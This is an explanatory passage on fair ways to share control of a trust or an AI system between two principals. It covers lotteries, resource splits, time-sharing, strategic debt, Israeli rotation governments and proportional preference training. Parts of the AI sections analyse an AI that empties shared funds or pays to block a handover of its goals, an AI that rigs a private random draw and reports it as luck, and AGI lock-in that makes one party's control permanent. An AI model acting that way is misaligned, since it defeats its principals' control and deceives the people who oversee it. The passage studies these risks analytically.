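The lie is risky if she's wrong about Ben's points. If he actually gives 33 to buildings, 20 to hiring and 47 to publicity, he outbids her on buildings and she wins publicity, which she barely wants. She gets about 38 points, compared with 80 if she had been honest. The method is therefore safer when the parties know little about each other, which is less likely after years of sharing a trust.

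Parties that choose ministries in turn can use a similar trick. If Ana knows that Ben doesn't want her favourite ministry, she can first take one that he does want and leave her favourite for later. The trustee could avoid such tricks by assigning areas without asking anyone, but would then have no way to give each principal the areas it values most.

### Bluffs and threats before a draw

Random dictatorship stops being strategyproof once the parties can bargain before the draw, as they do under proportional chances voting. A party can then gain, for example, by understating how much it values a compromise. Under the rule that maximises the product of Ana's and Ben's gains over the split, the programme gets 95.2% and clinics get 4.8% if both report honestly, whether the trustee is dividing money or chances. If Ana claims to value the programme at 0.65 rather than 0.7, clinics get 14.3%. Her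 real score rises from 71.4 to 74.3, and Ben's falls from 66.7 to 60.

Ben can bluff too. Each has a reason to slightly understate how much he or she values the programme, but if both claim to value it at less than half as much as their favourites, the trustee finds no deal that helps both, and they go back to 60 and 40.

A party can also threaten to vote for an extreme option. Suppose one option is to turn existing clinics into schools, which is worth −1 to Ana and 0.9 to Ben, who would still rather build new schools. Ben says his four delegates will vote to convert the clinics unless three of Ana's six vote for new schools.

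| What happens | Ana's expected value | Ben's expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes for their favourite | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Ben carries out the threat | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Ana gives in | 0.30 | 0.70 |

If Ana believes him, she should give in. But if she refuses, Ben loses 0.04 by carrying out the threat, so he has no immediate reason to do it. If Ana knows this, she can ignore the threat. So Ben has a reason to convince her that converting the clinics really is his first choice, since she would then expect him to vote for it anyway. In a long series of votes, he might also carry out one threat at a loss so that she believes the next one.

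Newberry and Ord expect bargaining to keep extreme options out of the draw, but Ben's threat works because Ana is willing to make concessions. Requiring a minimum level of support wouldn't stop him, since he has 40% of the votes.

Newberry and Ord note that designers of an imaginary parliament can assume away some incentives to misrepresent preferences, just as they can assume that the delegates believe in a fake lottery. There is also less to lie about inside one person's head, because Kira knows what Animal Welfare values and its delegates can't pretend to value something else. They could still make threats that don't depend on a lie, and she would have to decide whether to allow them. The trustee, however, can't assume away anything about Ana and Ben.

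### Splitting a theory into variants

A party might also try to gain by changing how many principals it counts as. Newberry and Ord give an example in which someone has 10% credence in egoism and 90% in utilitarianism, with the 90% divided equally among ten slightly different versions of utilitarianism. If she follows the single most probable theory, she acts as an egoist, because each version has only 9%. She would act as a utilitarian if she counted the ten versions as one theory.

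With proportional weights, the division makes no difference as long as the ten versions want the same thing:

10 × 0.09 = 0.90.

In a parliament of 100 delegates, utilitarianism has 90 whether they sit as one party or ten. Either way, together they get 90% of the money under a partition, 90% of the turns under a schedule and a 90% chance of winning under a lottery.

This protection can fail when the trustee rounds shares or uses a rule that ignores how many people are in each group. Under the d'Hondt method, a party with 60 seats won all five ministries against four rivals with 10 seats each. If it split into six parties of 10 seats, all ten parties would tie for the five ministries, and a fair draw would give its members three on average. The method therefore rewards parties for merging. The Egalitarian rule rewards splitting because it treats people with identical preferences as one person,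 which is why Mia gained by pretending to have nothing in common with Noor.

Bargaining can also reward a party for being counted as several people. Suppose ten copies of Ana each own $6,000 a year and the trustee multiplies all eleven principals' gains over the resource split. Ten of these gains are Ana's, so the product favours her much more strongly. Clinics get about 36% of the money instead of 5%, and her score rises from 71.4 to 80.8, while Ben's falls from 66.7 to 44.8. The trustee can prevent this by raising each gain to the power of its owner's weight. Ten exponents of 0.06 have the same effect as one of 0.6, so Ana gains nothing by counting as ten people.

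## Can the party in control now spoil later turns?

Under a fixed schedule of turns, Ana can't gain by lying, but she can use her turns to make Ben's less valuable. She might borrow against the trust's future income, sell land that the trust can't buy back, sign contracts that outlast her turn or refuse to step down.

Under time-sharing, one party can make a decision and leave the other to deal with the consequences. The other methods give Ana less opportunity to do this. Under a resource partition, her debts come out of her own share. After a single lottery for control, the winner remains responsible for any debts it takes on.

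### Borrowing against someone else's turn

Suppose Ana controls the trust this year and can borrow, without interest, against next year's $100,000. A year's spending on clinics is worth the square root of the amount in thousands of dollars, so $100,000 is worth 10. If *p* is the chance that she will also be in control next year and *b* is the amount she borrows, in thousands, she maximises

√(100 + *b*) + *p*√(100 − *b*).

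The best amount is *b* = 100(1 − *p*²)/(1 + *p*²).

| Chance that Ana stays in control | Amount she borrows | Left for next year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0 | $100,000 |
| 60% | $47,000 | $53,000 |
| 50% | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| 0% | $100,000 | $0 |

If Ben is certain to take over, she borrows everything. They still get one turn each, as scheduled, but her benefit rises from 10 to 14.1 and his falls from 10 to 0. Ben would do the same to her if he went first.

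This is a simple version of a 1990 model by the economists Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini. Pettersson Lidbom (2000), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Strategic Use of Debt*, gives the example of a government that prefers defence spending and expects to lose power to one that prefers welfare. The first government borrows because the repayments will come out of welfare spending, which it cares little about.

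The more the parties disagree, the more they borrow. Suppose Ana and Ben each value any amount spent on the other's project half as much as the same amount spent on their own. Each would then fund both projects, and Ana would borrow only about $22,000 before a handover that was sure to happen.

### Borrowing to tie a successor's hands

Parties can also disagree about how much to spend in total. Persson and Svensson (1989), in *Why a Stubborn Conservative would Run a Deficit*, consider a conservative government that wants low public spending and knows its successor will want more. The conservatives can cut taxes and borrow. The next government then has to repay the debt, and because each further tax rise does more damage to the economy than the last, it spends less than it would have liked. Spending ends up between the levels the two governments would have chosen if each had stayed in power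 throughout.

The strategy hurts the conservatives too, because taxes are too low now and too high later. Only "stubborn" conservatives borrow more than they would if they were staying in power, where "stubborn" means roughly that they care more about the level of spending than about the harm from badly timed taxes. A left-wing government has the opposite incentive, to raise taxes and pay off debt so that its successor finds it easier to spend.

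Left-wing governments that expect to lose therefore borrow more in Alesina and Tabellini's model but less in Persson and Svensson's.

In a 2001 *Journal of Political Economy* study, Pettersson Lidbom tested these predictions on data from 277 Swedish municipalities between 1974 and 1994. The municipalities suited the test because they had the same constitution, held elections on the same day every three years and could legally borrow. He excluded cases where neither bloc had a majority, leaving 1,628 observations.

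Nobody can observe how likely a government thought it was to lose. Pettersson Lidbom first used actual defeat as a proxy, but this is a noisy measure because some governments lose unexpectedly. He then estimated each municipality's typical risk from how often power changed hands there. Power never changed hands in 117 municipalities and did so at least three times in 90. He also controlled for inherited debt, income, population and the shares of young and old residents.

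| Government | Extra debt per person if certain to lose rather than certain to stay | As a share of average debt |
|---|---|---|
| Right-wing | +1,654 kronor | +15% |
| Left-wing | −1,279 kronor | −11% |

The results fit Persson and Svensson's model. An earlier version of the study, Pettersson Lidbom (1999), also found that new governments cut spending and raised taxes more if they inherited more debt, so borrowing did constrain successors.

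The main weakness is the measure of risk, because municipalities where power often changes hands may differ in other ways that affect debt. A statistical test found no sign of such lasting differences, though this doesn't rule them out. Pettersson Lidbom also describes a companion study that compares each municipality only with itself over time. The election-year rise in debt was 12% under right-wing governments that went on to lose and 6% under those that won. Under left-wing governments, it was 1.5% for those that lost and 7.2% for those that won. The four earlier empirical studies he knew of, which used American or international data, had found no systematic evidence of strategic borrowing.

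The Swedish blocs disagreed about total spending, and a change from left to right eventually cut it by about 12%. Ana and Ben disagree only about what to spend the money on. Their case is closer to Alesina and Tabellini's 1990 model, so the Swedish results don't show that the model is wrong for them. The study does suggest that real governments are more restrained than Ana in the two-year example. Even governments certain to lose changed their debt by only 11–15%, perhaps because they hoped to return to power.

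### When parties have reason to hold back

A party that expects to regain control may treat its rival well so that the rival will do the same. For example, suppose Ana and Ben have equal weights, neither can borrow, and whoever is in control decides how to divide that year's $100,000. Each values the full amount at 10 and half of it at about 7.1. They agree to split the money evenly every year. If either breaks the deal, each will keep everything whenever in control from then on.

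If a coin toss decides who is in control each year, the party in control gains 2.9 this year by breaking the deal but loses 2.1 in each later year, because an even chance of 10 or nothing is worth only 5. The deal therefore holds only if the parties are patient enough. If *s* is the chance that the party in control stays there for another year, the discount factor has to be at least √2/(2 + √2 − 2*s*).

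| How control changes | Lowest discount factor at which the deal holds |
|---|---|
| The parties always alternate | 0.41 |
| A coin toss each year | 0.59 |
| The party in control has a 90% chance of staying | 0.88 |

Regular alternation makes the deal easier to sustain because the party in control knows it will soon depend on the other's goodwill. *Power Fluctuations and Political Economy* (Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski, 2009) finds the same in a more general model, and notes that this contradicts the common view that a stable ruling group is better for policy. But the deal requires diminishing returns. If the second $50,000 were worth as much as the first, Ana and Ben would gain nothing by splitting each year's money.

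In *The dynamics of political compromise*, Dixit, Grossman and Gul (2000) study similar deals between parties whose strength rises and falls. In the best deals that neither party would want to break, a ruling party's share depends partly on its current strength and partly on whether it has been stronger since it last came to power. Ana's share after a bad election could therefore differ from that of a party that had never been stronger.

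These models leave out debt. Cunha and Ornelas (2017), in *The Limits of Political Compromise*, add it and find that it can reverse the effect of alternation. In their model, every party likes to overspend while in office but suffers when others do. If governments can't borrow and the temptation to overspend isn't too great, more competing parties make restraint easier to sustain, because each expects to spend most of its time in opposition, where it gains nothing from overspending.

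When governments can borrow without limit and are strongly tempted to overspend, restraint is easier with few parties. A government that breaks the deal can borrow so much that holding office is worth little afterwards. This deters a party that expects to return soon, but not one that has many rivals and may never return. Cunha and Ornelas conclude that a country should limit either debt or turnover, but not both. They find that the available data are consistent with this. However, they rely on partial correlations between countries and describe their model as deliberately simple.

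Whether Ana holds back depends on what she can take from later turns and what she expects to gain from Ben's future cooperation. In the last year before the trust ends, or before a final handover, she has no such cooperation to lose.

### Three rotation agreements in Israel

Israel has more experience than any other country with *rotation governments*, in which coalition partners agree to take turns as prime minister. Three agreements show how a handover can succeed or fail.

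| Agreement | Legally binding? | First prime minister | Second prime minister | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | No | Shimon Peres | Yitzhak Shamir | Shamir took over in October 1986 |
| 2020 | Yes | Benjamin Netanyahu | Benny Gantz | The coalition collapsed before the handover |
| 2021 | Yes | Naftali Bennett | Yair Lapid | Lapid took over early, as caretaker |

Israel's 1984 election left neither of the two largest parties able to govern without the other. Their deal to rotate the premiership had no legal force, and Peres could dismiss Shamir's ministers. He forced out the finance minister, a member of Shamir's party, over Shamir's objections, but the handover still took place.

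In 2020, Israel's parliament changed constitutional law to make rotation binding. The first prime minister's term would end automatically on the handover date, and he couldn't dismiss his partner's ministers without the partner's consent. Gantz was due to take over from Netanyahu in November 2021, but Netanyahu blocked the 2020 budget, which brought down the government and triggered an election without making Gantz prime minister. The law protected Gantz's turn only if the coalition survived until the handover.

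Bennett was due to hand over to Lapid in August 2023, but their coalition lost its majority in 2022. Under the law, the handover took place immediately if the sitting prime minister dissolved parliament early, so Lapid became prime minister on 1 July 2022. He led a caretaker government for about six months instead of serving two full years.

The non-binding agreement worked and the first binding one failed, but three cases are too few to show that legal force makes no difference. Elsewhere, prime ministers handed over power as agreed in Mauritius in 2003, Ireland in 2022 and Romania in 2023, while coalitions in Malaysia and Bulgaria collapsed before the handover. Israel repealed its rotation law in May 2025, effective from the next parliament.

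### Decisions that outlast a turn

Ben can eventually repay a debt, but some acts can't be undone. Suppose the trust owns an old forest, which Ana wants to clear for farmland and Ben wants to preserve. Ana controls the estate for six years and Ben for four. If Ana goes first, she clears the forest before Ben's first turn. If Ben goes first, he only delays the clearing by four years. One turn is enough to destroy something, so a party that wants to preserve it needs control every year.

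The order of turns matters more when both parties want to do something irreversible. If there is only one building site, and a clinic or school on it would last fifty years, whichever party goes first decides how the site is used for the rest of the trust's life, however much weight the other party has.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) describe a far more extreme case in *AGI and Lock-in*. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do, would make it possible to preserve detailed values or goals perfectly. AGI-based institutions could then pursue those goals competently for at least millions of years. Past regimes have changed through foreign intervention, the ageing and death of their leaders, and new technologies or social conditions that favoured different values. If AGI could protect an institution from all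 of these, the party in control could make its turn permanent.

The argument concerns what would be technologically feasible, so it doesn't show that anyone would do this. But if it is right, the important turn is the one during which such an institution first becomes possible, which may not be the first turn. Two parties could alternate fairly for decades, and everything could still depend on which one was in control when that happened. An AI system whose goal was due to change at a handover could have the same incentive as a ruling party to prevent the handover.

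### Protecting later turns

Shorter turns make voluntary restraint easier because each party needs the other's goodwill sooner. Suppose Ana and Ben always alternate and have a yearly discount factor of 0.8. With four-year turns, a benefit keeps only 41% of its value from one turn to the next, just too little to sustain the even split. With one-year turns it keeps 80%, which is more than enough. Fudenberg and Maskin's short cycles, which keep the value of each party's remaining turns close to its target, help for a similar reason. But short turns don't protect the forest, because even a short turn gives Ana time to sign a logging contract. They also interrupt projects that need several years without a break.

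The trustee can also protect common stocks by letting each party spend only the income from its own turn. In the two-year example, a ban on borrowing gives Ana and Ben 10 each. Before they know who will go first, both should welcome the ban, because an even chance of 14.1 or nothing is worth only 7.1.

Governments often weaken such limits by raising them. Arce and Villa (2026), in *Sovereign Risk with Endogenous Debt Limits*, find that a debt ceiling can still work as a partial commitment if raising it carries a political or institutional penalty. In their model, the ceiling lowers the interest that lenders charge, even if total borrowing doesn't fall. This is good for the country but helps Ben only a little, because he has to repay whatever Ana borrows.

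A debt ceiling also leaves Ana other ways to run down her successor's resources. She could neglect repairs or spend her year's income on buildings useful only as clinics. Cunha and Ornelas note that other researchers have extended the theory of strategic debt to investment in physical capital. In their own model, a strict ceiling can also make voluntary restraint harder to sustain when there are only two parties. This matters much less for Ana and Ben as long as the trustee can enforce the rules, because they don't have to rely on each other's restraint.

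For irreversible acts, the trustee could require both parties' consent. Ben's veto would save the forest, but it would also give him everything he wants there with a weight of only 0.4. He could demand large concessions for giving it up, or use it to block a sale that the trust badly needs. A veto also can't stop damage caused by inaction, such as letting a building collapse. Dixit and colleagues find that requiring a supermajority to constrain the use of power can lead to less compromise, plausibly because a party with a veto has less to fear from losing power and so less reason to be generous while in power. Vetoes are safer when they cover a short list of acts, such as selling land, and when the trustee can compensate the losing side elsewhere.

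The agreement should also say what happens if it ends early. The Israeli cases suggest that any early end, including one caused by failing to pass a budget, should trigger the handover. Ana and Ben have an advantage that a prime minister's coalition partner usually lacks, because a trustee keeps legal control of the money. Ana only gives instructions, and the trustee can stop following them when her turn ends.

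If some early decisions will still bind later turns, the trustee can draw lots for who goes first, and the odds should match the parties' weights. Suppose the first turn fixes half of the trust's total value and Ana and Ben share the rest 60/40. With a 60% chance of going first, Ana expects 60% of the total, but with a fair coin she expects only 55%. The draw makes the order fair in advance, but whoever goes first still has an incentive to exploit the position. If the first turn fixes everything, time-sharing is the same as a lottery for control.

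## Can one AI system carry out each method?

So far the trustee has been a person following instructions. Researchers who put an AI system in this role usually give it an *objective*, a rule that scores possible outcomes, and assume that it takes the action with the highest expected score. Some methods fit this design easily, while others need a rule outside the objective.

A lottery for control is the easiest method for one AI system to carry out. Ana and Ben draw lots, the designer gives the AI the winner's aims, and from then on the AI has one ordinary goal. Critch and Russell's model allows for this, since an agent can choose at random between complete policies at the start and then follow the chosen one to the end.

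To split resources, the AI can keep separate accounts. It plans how to spend Ana's $60,000 according to her aims alone and Ben's $40,000 according to his. The designer still has to decide who pays shared costs, such as rent, and which rule settles trades.

The AI can instead maximise a single objective that yields the shares, such as the weighted Nash product. The designer then has to choose whether to take the logarithm of each principal's actual share or expected share. If the AI uses the actual share, it will always divide the money rather than draw lots, because the logarithm of a share falls without limit as the share approaches zero. If it uses the expected share, a 60/40 division and a 60/40 draw score the same. The scoring period also matters. An AI that scores each year separately divides the money 60/40 every year, but one that scores only the total for the decade could equally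 well give Ana all the money for six years and Ben all of it for four.

### An AI that changes goals

Time-sharing is harder. In the obvious design, the AI has Ana's aims during her turns and Ben's during his. Before each handover, like a government that expects to lose power, the AI has reason to act against the aims it will have next.

Suppose an AI manages a stock of $100,000 that has to last two years. Ana and Ben have equal weights, so Ana gets the first year and Ben gets the second. Ana values a year's spending on clinics at the square root of the amount in thousands of dollars, and Ben values spending on schools the same way. The result depends on the design and on what the AI knows.

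| Design | Year 1 | Year 2 | Ana's value | Ben's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals change, and the AI doesn't foresee it | $50,000 to clinics | $50,000 to schools | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Goals change, and the AI foresees it | $100,000 to clinics | Nothing left | 10 | 0 |
| Goals change, but the AI can pay $10,000 to prevent it | $45,000 to clinics | $45,000 to clinics | 13.4 | 0 |
| One fixed objective | $50,000 to clinics | $50,000 to schools | 7.1 | 7.1 |

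In the first row, the AI saves half the money because it wrongly expects to spend it on clinics next year. Ben gets his share only because of this mistake. An AI that foresees the change spends everything at once, just as Ana borrowed all she could when Ben was certain to take over. If it can block the change, it will pay up to half the money to do so.

Some learning methods make the mistake in the first row. In *reinforcement learning*, an AI learns which actions to take from numerical rewards. A common version estimates an action's value by assuming that the best possible action will follow. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, explain that this fails when several moral theories share control of one agent, because each theory's estimate assumes that the same theory will choose the next action. Earlier researchers called this the *illusion of control*.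 Ecoffet and Lehman correct it by using the action the agent actually takes next. This makes the estimates accurate, but accurate foresight gives an AI that changes goals a reason to empty the stock.

In the last row, the conflict disappears because the AI has the same objective in both years: the value of clinics in year one plus the value of schools in year two. Only its actions change at the handover. In year one it has no reason to prevent the handover, because clinics in year two would add nothing to its score.

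The fixed objective has to compare Ana's year with Ben's, so the division again depends on the scale of their values. If Ben's values were twice as large, the AI would spend $20,000 on clinics and save $80,000 for schools. If the objective added the logarithms of the two values instead, the AI would divide the stock evenly whatever the scale. Multiplying the logarithms by 0.6 and 0.4 would divide it 60/40.

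The designer must also decide how to count results that outlast a turn. If a clinic built in year one counts only while Ana's turn lasts, the AI has no reason to build anything durable for her. If its later years count too, the AI has some reason to protect the clinic during Ben's turn, though it weighs this against Ben's score. The solution also assumes that designers can give an AI exactly the objective they wrote down. If training leaves it with a slightly different goal, it may still resist the handover.

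### Why an AI would not choose to draw lots

An AI that maximises expected utility never strictly prefers a draw to the best of the options in it. If a draw picks plan A with probability *p* and plan B otherwise, then

expected utility of the draw = *p* × (expected utility of A) + (1 − *p*) × (expected utility of B).

An average of two numbers can't be higher than the larger one. Suppose the trust owns a single building that can hold either a clinic or a school, and the AI maximises 0.6 times Ana's utility plus 0.4 times Ben's. A clinic scores 0.6 and a school scores 0.4. A 60/40 draw scores

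0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52,

so the AI opens a clinic. If the plans tied, it would be willing to draw, but it would be just as willing to use odds of 90/10 or to ignore the result.

The reason is an axiom of expected utility theory called *independence*. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) explains that once one branch of a gamble has come up, a choice within that branch shouldn't depend on what could have happened on the others. But what could have happened matters a great deal to people who care about fair chances. Ben may accept a clinic because a school had a 40% chance, but that chance makes no difference to an AI that scores only clinics and schools.

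A designer could use an objective that does favour a draw, such as the weighted Nash product of expected shares. This product is 0.51 for a 60/40 draw over the building and zero for choosing the clinic or the school outright. But if the draw picks the school and the AI then applies the same formula again, accepting that result scores zero and a new draw scores 0.51. The AI would therefore draw again after every result.

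The draw therefore has to come from a rule or a commitment. Ana and Ben could draw lots before the designer sets the AI's goal, or the designer could require the AI to act on the first result. Holding the draw outside the AI is safer, because an AI that generates the random number in private could pick a clinic every time and report it as luck. If someone else publishes the number after Ana and Ben have agreed on the odds, both of them can check it.

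### Principals who differ in patience

An AI that combines its principals' aims into one plan has a further difficulty if some of them are more patient than others. In *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), the economists Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv consider people who share a single stream of benefits over time but discount the future at different rates. They prove that every efficient way of combining these people's preferences is either dictatorial or *time-inconsistent*, meaning that a plan chosen today can stop looking best tomorrow even if nothing unexpected has happened. An earlier version, *Collective Time Preferences*, notes that this holds even if everyone values each moment's benefits identically. The result also applies to a single decision-maker with several "personalities", so it is relevant to one AI with several principals.

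Pitis gives an example of how badly this can turn out. An agent chooses each day between work and play. Its objective is the sum of two parts, one that values play and has a discount factor of 0.5, and one that values work and has a discount factor of 0.9. A day of play is worth 0.5 and a day of work is worth 0.3.

| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play for one day, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |
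| Always work | 3.00 |
| Always play | 1.00 |

The agent plays today and intends to work from tomorrow. The next day it faces the same table, so it plays again. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst of the four plans.

This happens because the agent gives play very little weight when planning for the future, but full weight once that future arrives. Pitis proves that, when discount factors can differ, no reward based only on the current situation and action can avoid this problem and also meet a few standard conditions on rational choice. The agent needs some memory of what it has already done, so Pitis has it track one extra number for each objective.

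People don't seem to handle this well either. In lab experiments that Jackson and Yariv (2011) describe in a draft of *Collective Dynamic Choice*, three quarters of the participants who acted as "social planners" were biased towards the present, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent.

The theorem has a hidden assumption, according to Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*. Jackson and Yariv require the group to rank future plans in the same way whenever it considers them, so everyone's weight starts afresh each day. Without this requirement, a group can be consistent as long as each person's weight after *t* periods is proportional to

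starting weight × (discount factor)^*t*.

In Pitis's example, play and work have equal weights on the first day, but on the second day play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Working from then on scores 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing for another day first scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, so the agent goes to work as planned.

The drawback is that current weights change over time. If Ana and Ben start at 60/40 with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8, their weights after ten years are about 83/17. Millner and Heal show that this is less unfair to Ben than it looks, because the AI would choose the same plans if it measured each person's utility over the whole period, discounted back to the start, and kept the weights at 60/40 throughout. Ben's aims have more influence in the early years, which he cares about most. This argument fails if new people join later. Millner and Heal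 suggest that restarting the weights is more plausible for decisions between generations. Someone who joins the trust in year ten might well object to weights that depend on how long ago other people made a deal.

Ana and Ben can avoid the problem by not sharing a plan. With separate accounts, the AI uses Ana's discount factor for her money and Ben's for his. After a single draw, it uses the winner's discount factor. A fixed schedule also works if the AI doesn't recalculate it each year.

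### Principals who disagree about facts

Weights also move when principals make different predictions. Critch and Russell's cake example, where each person expects to do better from a bet on the cake's colour than from an even split, is one case of a general theorem. A policy is Pareto-optimal, they prove, only if there are starting weights such that the AI always maximises a weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities, with each principal's current weight proportional to

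starting weight × probability that this principal gave to everything the AI has observed so far.

The AI also has to use each principal's own beliefs when it works out how well an action would serve that principal.

Suppose Ana and Ben start at 60/40. Ana thinks there is a 30% chance that the government will pay for a new road, and Ben thinks the chance is 90%.

| What happens | Ana: weight × probability | Ben: weight × probability | New weights |
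|---|---|---|---|
| The government pays | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 33/67 |
| It doesn't pay | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 | 91/9 |

Ana can expect an average weight of 0.74 afterwards by her own beliefs, and Ben can expect 0.61 by his, so both think they are getting a good deal. The arithmetic is the same as in Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence. The AI acts as if it were trying to find out which principal is right about the world, except that it also gives the better predictor's aims more weight.

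The rule for different levels of patience has the same form. If Ana thinks the trust has a 90% chance of surviving each year and Ben thinks 80%, each year it survives counts as a successful prediction for Ana. Ten such years again bring the weights to 83/17.

*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) presents a small agent that follows this rule. The agent moves around a grid representing a frozen lake. One principal wants it to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. The other wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that it slips onto the wrong square on 20% of its moves.

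In a world without slipping, the agent first headed for goal 2. After eight successful moves, it turned and went to goal 1. Each success had multiplied the first principal's weight relative to the second's by 1/0.8, or 1.25, so eight successes raised it about sixfold. In a world with slipping, the agent slipped on its first move. The first principal had considered slipping impossible, so its weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2.

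Desai and colleagues also used simulations to estimate what the losing principal would expect at each point, given its own beliefs. When the agent turned towards goal 1, the second principal's expectations dropped sharply. Desai and colleagues point out that a principal in this position might be tempted to end the cooperation. The experiment confirms that an agent can follow the theorem in a very simple world, but one where the principals could not end the cooperation.

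The theorem is hard to combine with fixed proportions. The 60/40 weights apply only at the start, and a principal who was certain of something false can permanently lose all their weight. Weight can also shift because of facts irrelevant to either principal's aims, such as the colour of a cake. If the aunt wanted Ben to have a continuing say, the trustee should keep the weights fixed and accept that Ana and Ben will miss some bets they both like. Under a resource partition, they can still bet with money from their own accounts, and neither has to stake more than they choose.

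Critch and Russell assume that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Real people would often change their minds on learning that the other person disagreed. Pitis also objects that the policy is bad for the group if the AI knows more than its principals. Suppose the AI already knows that the cake will be red. Settling the bet gives Alice the whole cake, worth 30 to her, whereas halving it would give each principal 20. Pitis suggests trying to bring the principals' beliefs together instead.

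### Moral theories in a trolley problem

Ecoffet and Lehman's agents were an early attempt to build proportional influence into a reinforcement learning system. They tested them on small grid versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless someone intervenes. The agent divides its credence between a utilitarian theory, which counts everyone harmed, and a deontological one, which counts only people harmed by the agent's own actions. Ecoffet and Lehman wanted each theory's influence to depend on its credence and not on the scale of its scores. They tried two voting rules:

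- In *Nash voting*, a sub-agent for each theory has the same budget of votes for a whole series of decisions. It can spend them for or against any action, and the system multiplies its votes by the theory's credence.
- In *variance voting*, the system rescales each theory's scores so that they vary equally on average, then multiplies them by the credences and adds them up.

Nash voting resembles a resource partition, with influence as the resource. It worked poorly when there was only one decision. Each sub-agent cast all its votes for its preferred action, so the theory with more credence always won, whether one person or ten stood in the trolley's path. With two trolley problems in a row, the sub-agents had a reason to save votes for the more important one, and the number of people affected the outcome.

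In another task, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, do nothing, or compromise by diverting the trolley towards two people. Nash voting almost never chose the compromise, but variance voting chose it when the credences were fairly close. To see why, suppose that this is the agent's only decision, ten people are in danger, and the credences are 60% utilitarian and 40% deontological.

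| Action | Utilitarian score | Rescaled | Deontological score | Rescaled | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | 0.83 | −4 | −1.37 | −0.05 |
| Divert towards two people | −2 | 0.58 | −1 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Do nothing | −10 | −1.41 | 0 | 0.98 | −0.45 |

Variance voting has a different weakness. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that harms 300 people and that neither theory would choose. The agent never took it, but adding it often changed the agent's decision from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. The extra option widened the range of utilitarian scores much more than the range of deontological ones, so rescaling shrank the utilitarian difference between hitting one person and hitting several. Nash voting didn't have this problem.

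Neither rule gives principals shares of the results. Once the rescaling is fixed, variance voting maximises a weighted sum, so if Ana and Ben faced the same two-way choice a hundred times, one of them could win every time. The evidence is also limited, because Ecoffet and Lehman trained each version only once, on tiny grids. Nash voting was often unstable in these tests. They left larger and more realistic tests for later research.

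### Language models that answer in proportion

More recent work applies similar ideas to language models. Developers often train these models by asking people which of two answers they prefer, then making the preferred kind of answer more likely. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in principle, if just over half of people prefer one answer and the rest prefer another, the standard methods teach the model to give the majority's answer every time. A tiny change in opinion can make the model switch entirely to the other answer.

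They want the probability of each answer to match the share of people who like it best, as it would under random dictatorship. But comparisons between pairs don't contain enough information for this. Suppose half the population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50/50, and nobody likes B best. If all six possible rankings were equally common, every pair would also split 50/50, but a third of people would like B best. No method that uses only the comparisons can tell these two populations apart.

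Kim and colleagues therefore look for an upper limit on each answer's share of first choices. If only 40% of people prefer an answer to some rival, at most 40% can like it best. The model gives each answer a probability in proportion to its limit. With only two answers, clinics and schools, this gives exactly 60% and 40%. With the health-education programme as a third answer, it works like this:

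| Answer | Weakest result against a rival | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Clinics | 0.6 | 43% |
| Schools | 0.4 | 29% |
| Programme | 0.4 | 29% |

The programme can be chosen even though it is nobody's favourite. Ana and Ben each value it at 0.7, so their expected values are 0.63 and 0.49, compared with 0.60 and 0.40 under random dictatorship. This gain is partly luck, because if they valued the programme at only 0.1, the comparisons and the probabilities would be the same but both would do worse than under random dictatorship.

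Kim and colleagues tested the method by training a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. In the table, the preference rate is how often the evaluators would prefer the trained model's answers to the original model's. The other figure compares the worst-served group's share of the answers with its share of the population, with 100% meaning full proportionality.

| Task | Standard method: preference rate | Standard method: worst-served group | Proportional method: preference rate | Proportional method: worst-served group |
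|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite colours | 86% | 0% | 62% | 9% |
| Level of expertise | 77% | 13% | 76% | 14% |
| Writing style | 85% | 38% | 84% | 50% |

The standard method here is direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The proportional method helped the worst-served group in every case. In the colour task, however, that group still got less than a tenth of what it was due, and the average evaluator was much less satisfied. The colour preferences were simulated, and another language model supplied the comparisons for the other two tasks. Kim and colleagues call their findings initial evidence and say that measuring proportionality in language models remains an open problem.

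When a model is trained in this way, each answer is a new lottery. Over many queries, the result looks more like time-sharing with turns in random order. If an operator uses the randomness setting to make the model always give its most likely answer, a model that answered "clinics" 60% of the time and "schools" 40% of the time will answer "clinics" every time.

### A different answer for each user

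Developers can also avoid giving everyone the same answer by adapting the model to each user. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how an agent could have a separate utility function for each stakeholder. The agent would learn a set of policies that cover the possible trade-offs between objectives, so it could also adjust when someone's preferences change. The paper reports no existing agent of this kind that serves both several values and several stakeholders.

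This approach is closest to a resource partition, since Ana's questions get answers that suit her and Ben's get answers that suit him. But the shares depend on how much each person uses the model. If Ben asks nine questions for every one of Ana's, he gets 90% of the answers, whatever weights the aunt set, unless the operator limits his use. The approach depends on identifying whose aims to serve, and as Kim and colleagues note, developers often have no labels for the groups in their data. The approach also doesn't help with decisions that affect everyone, such as who should get the trust's only building.

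### Taking turns on purpose

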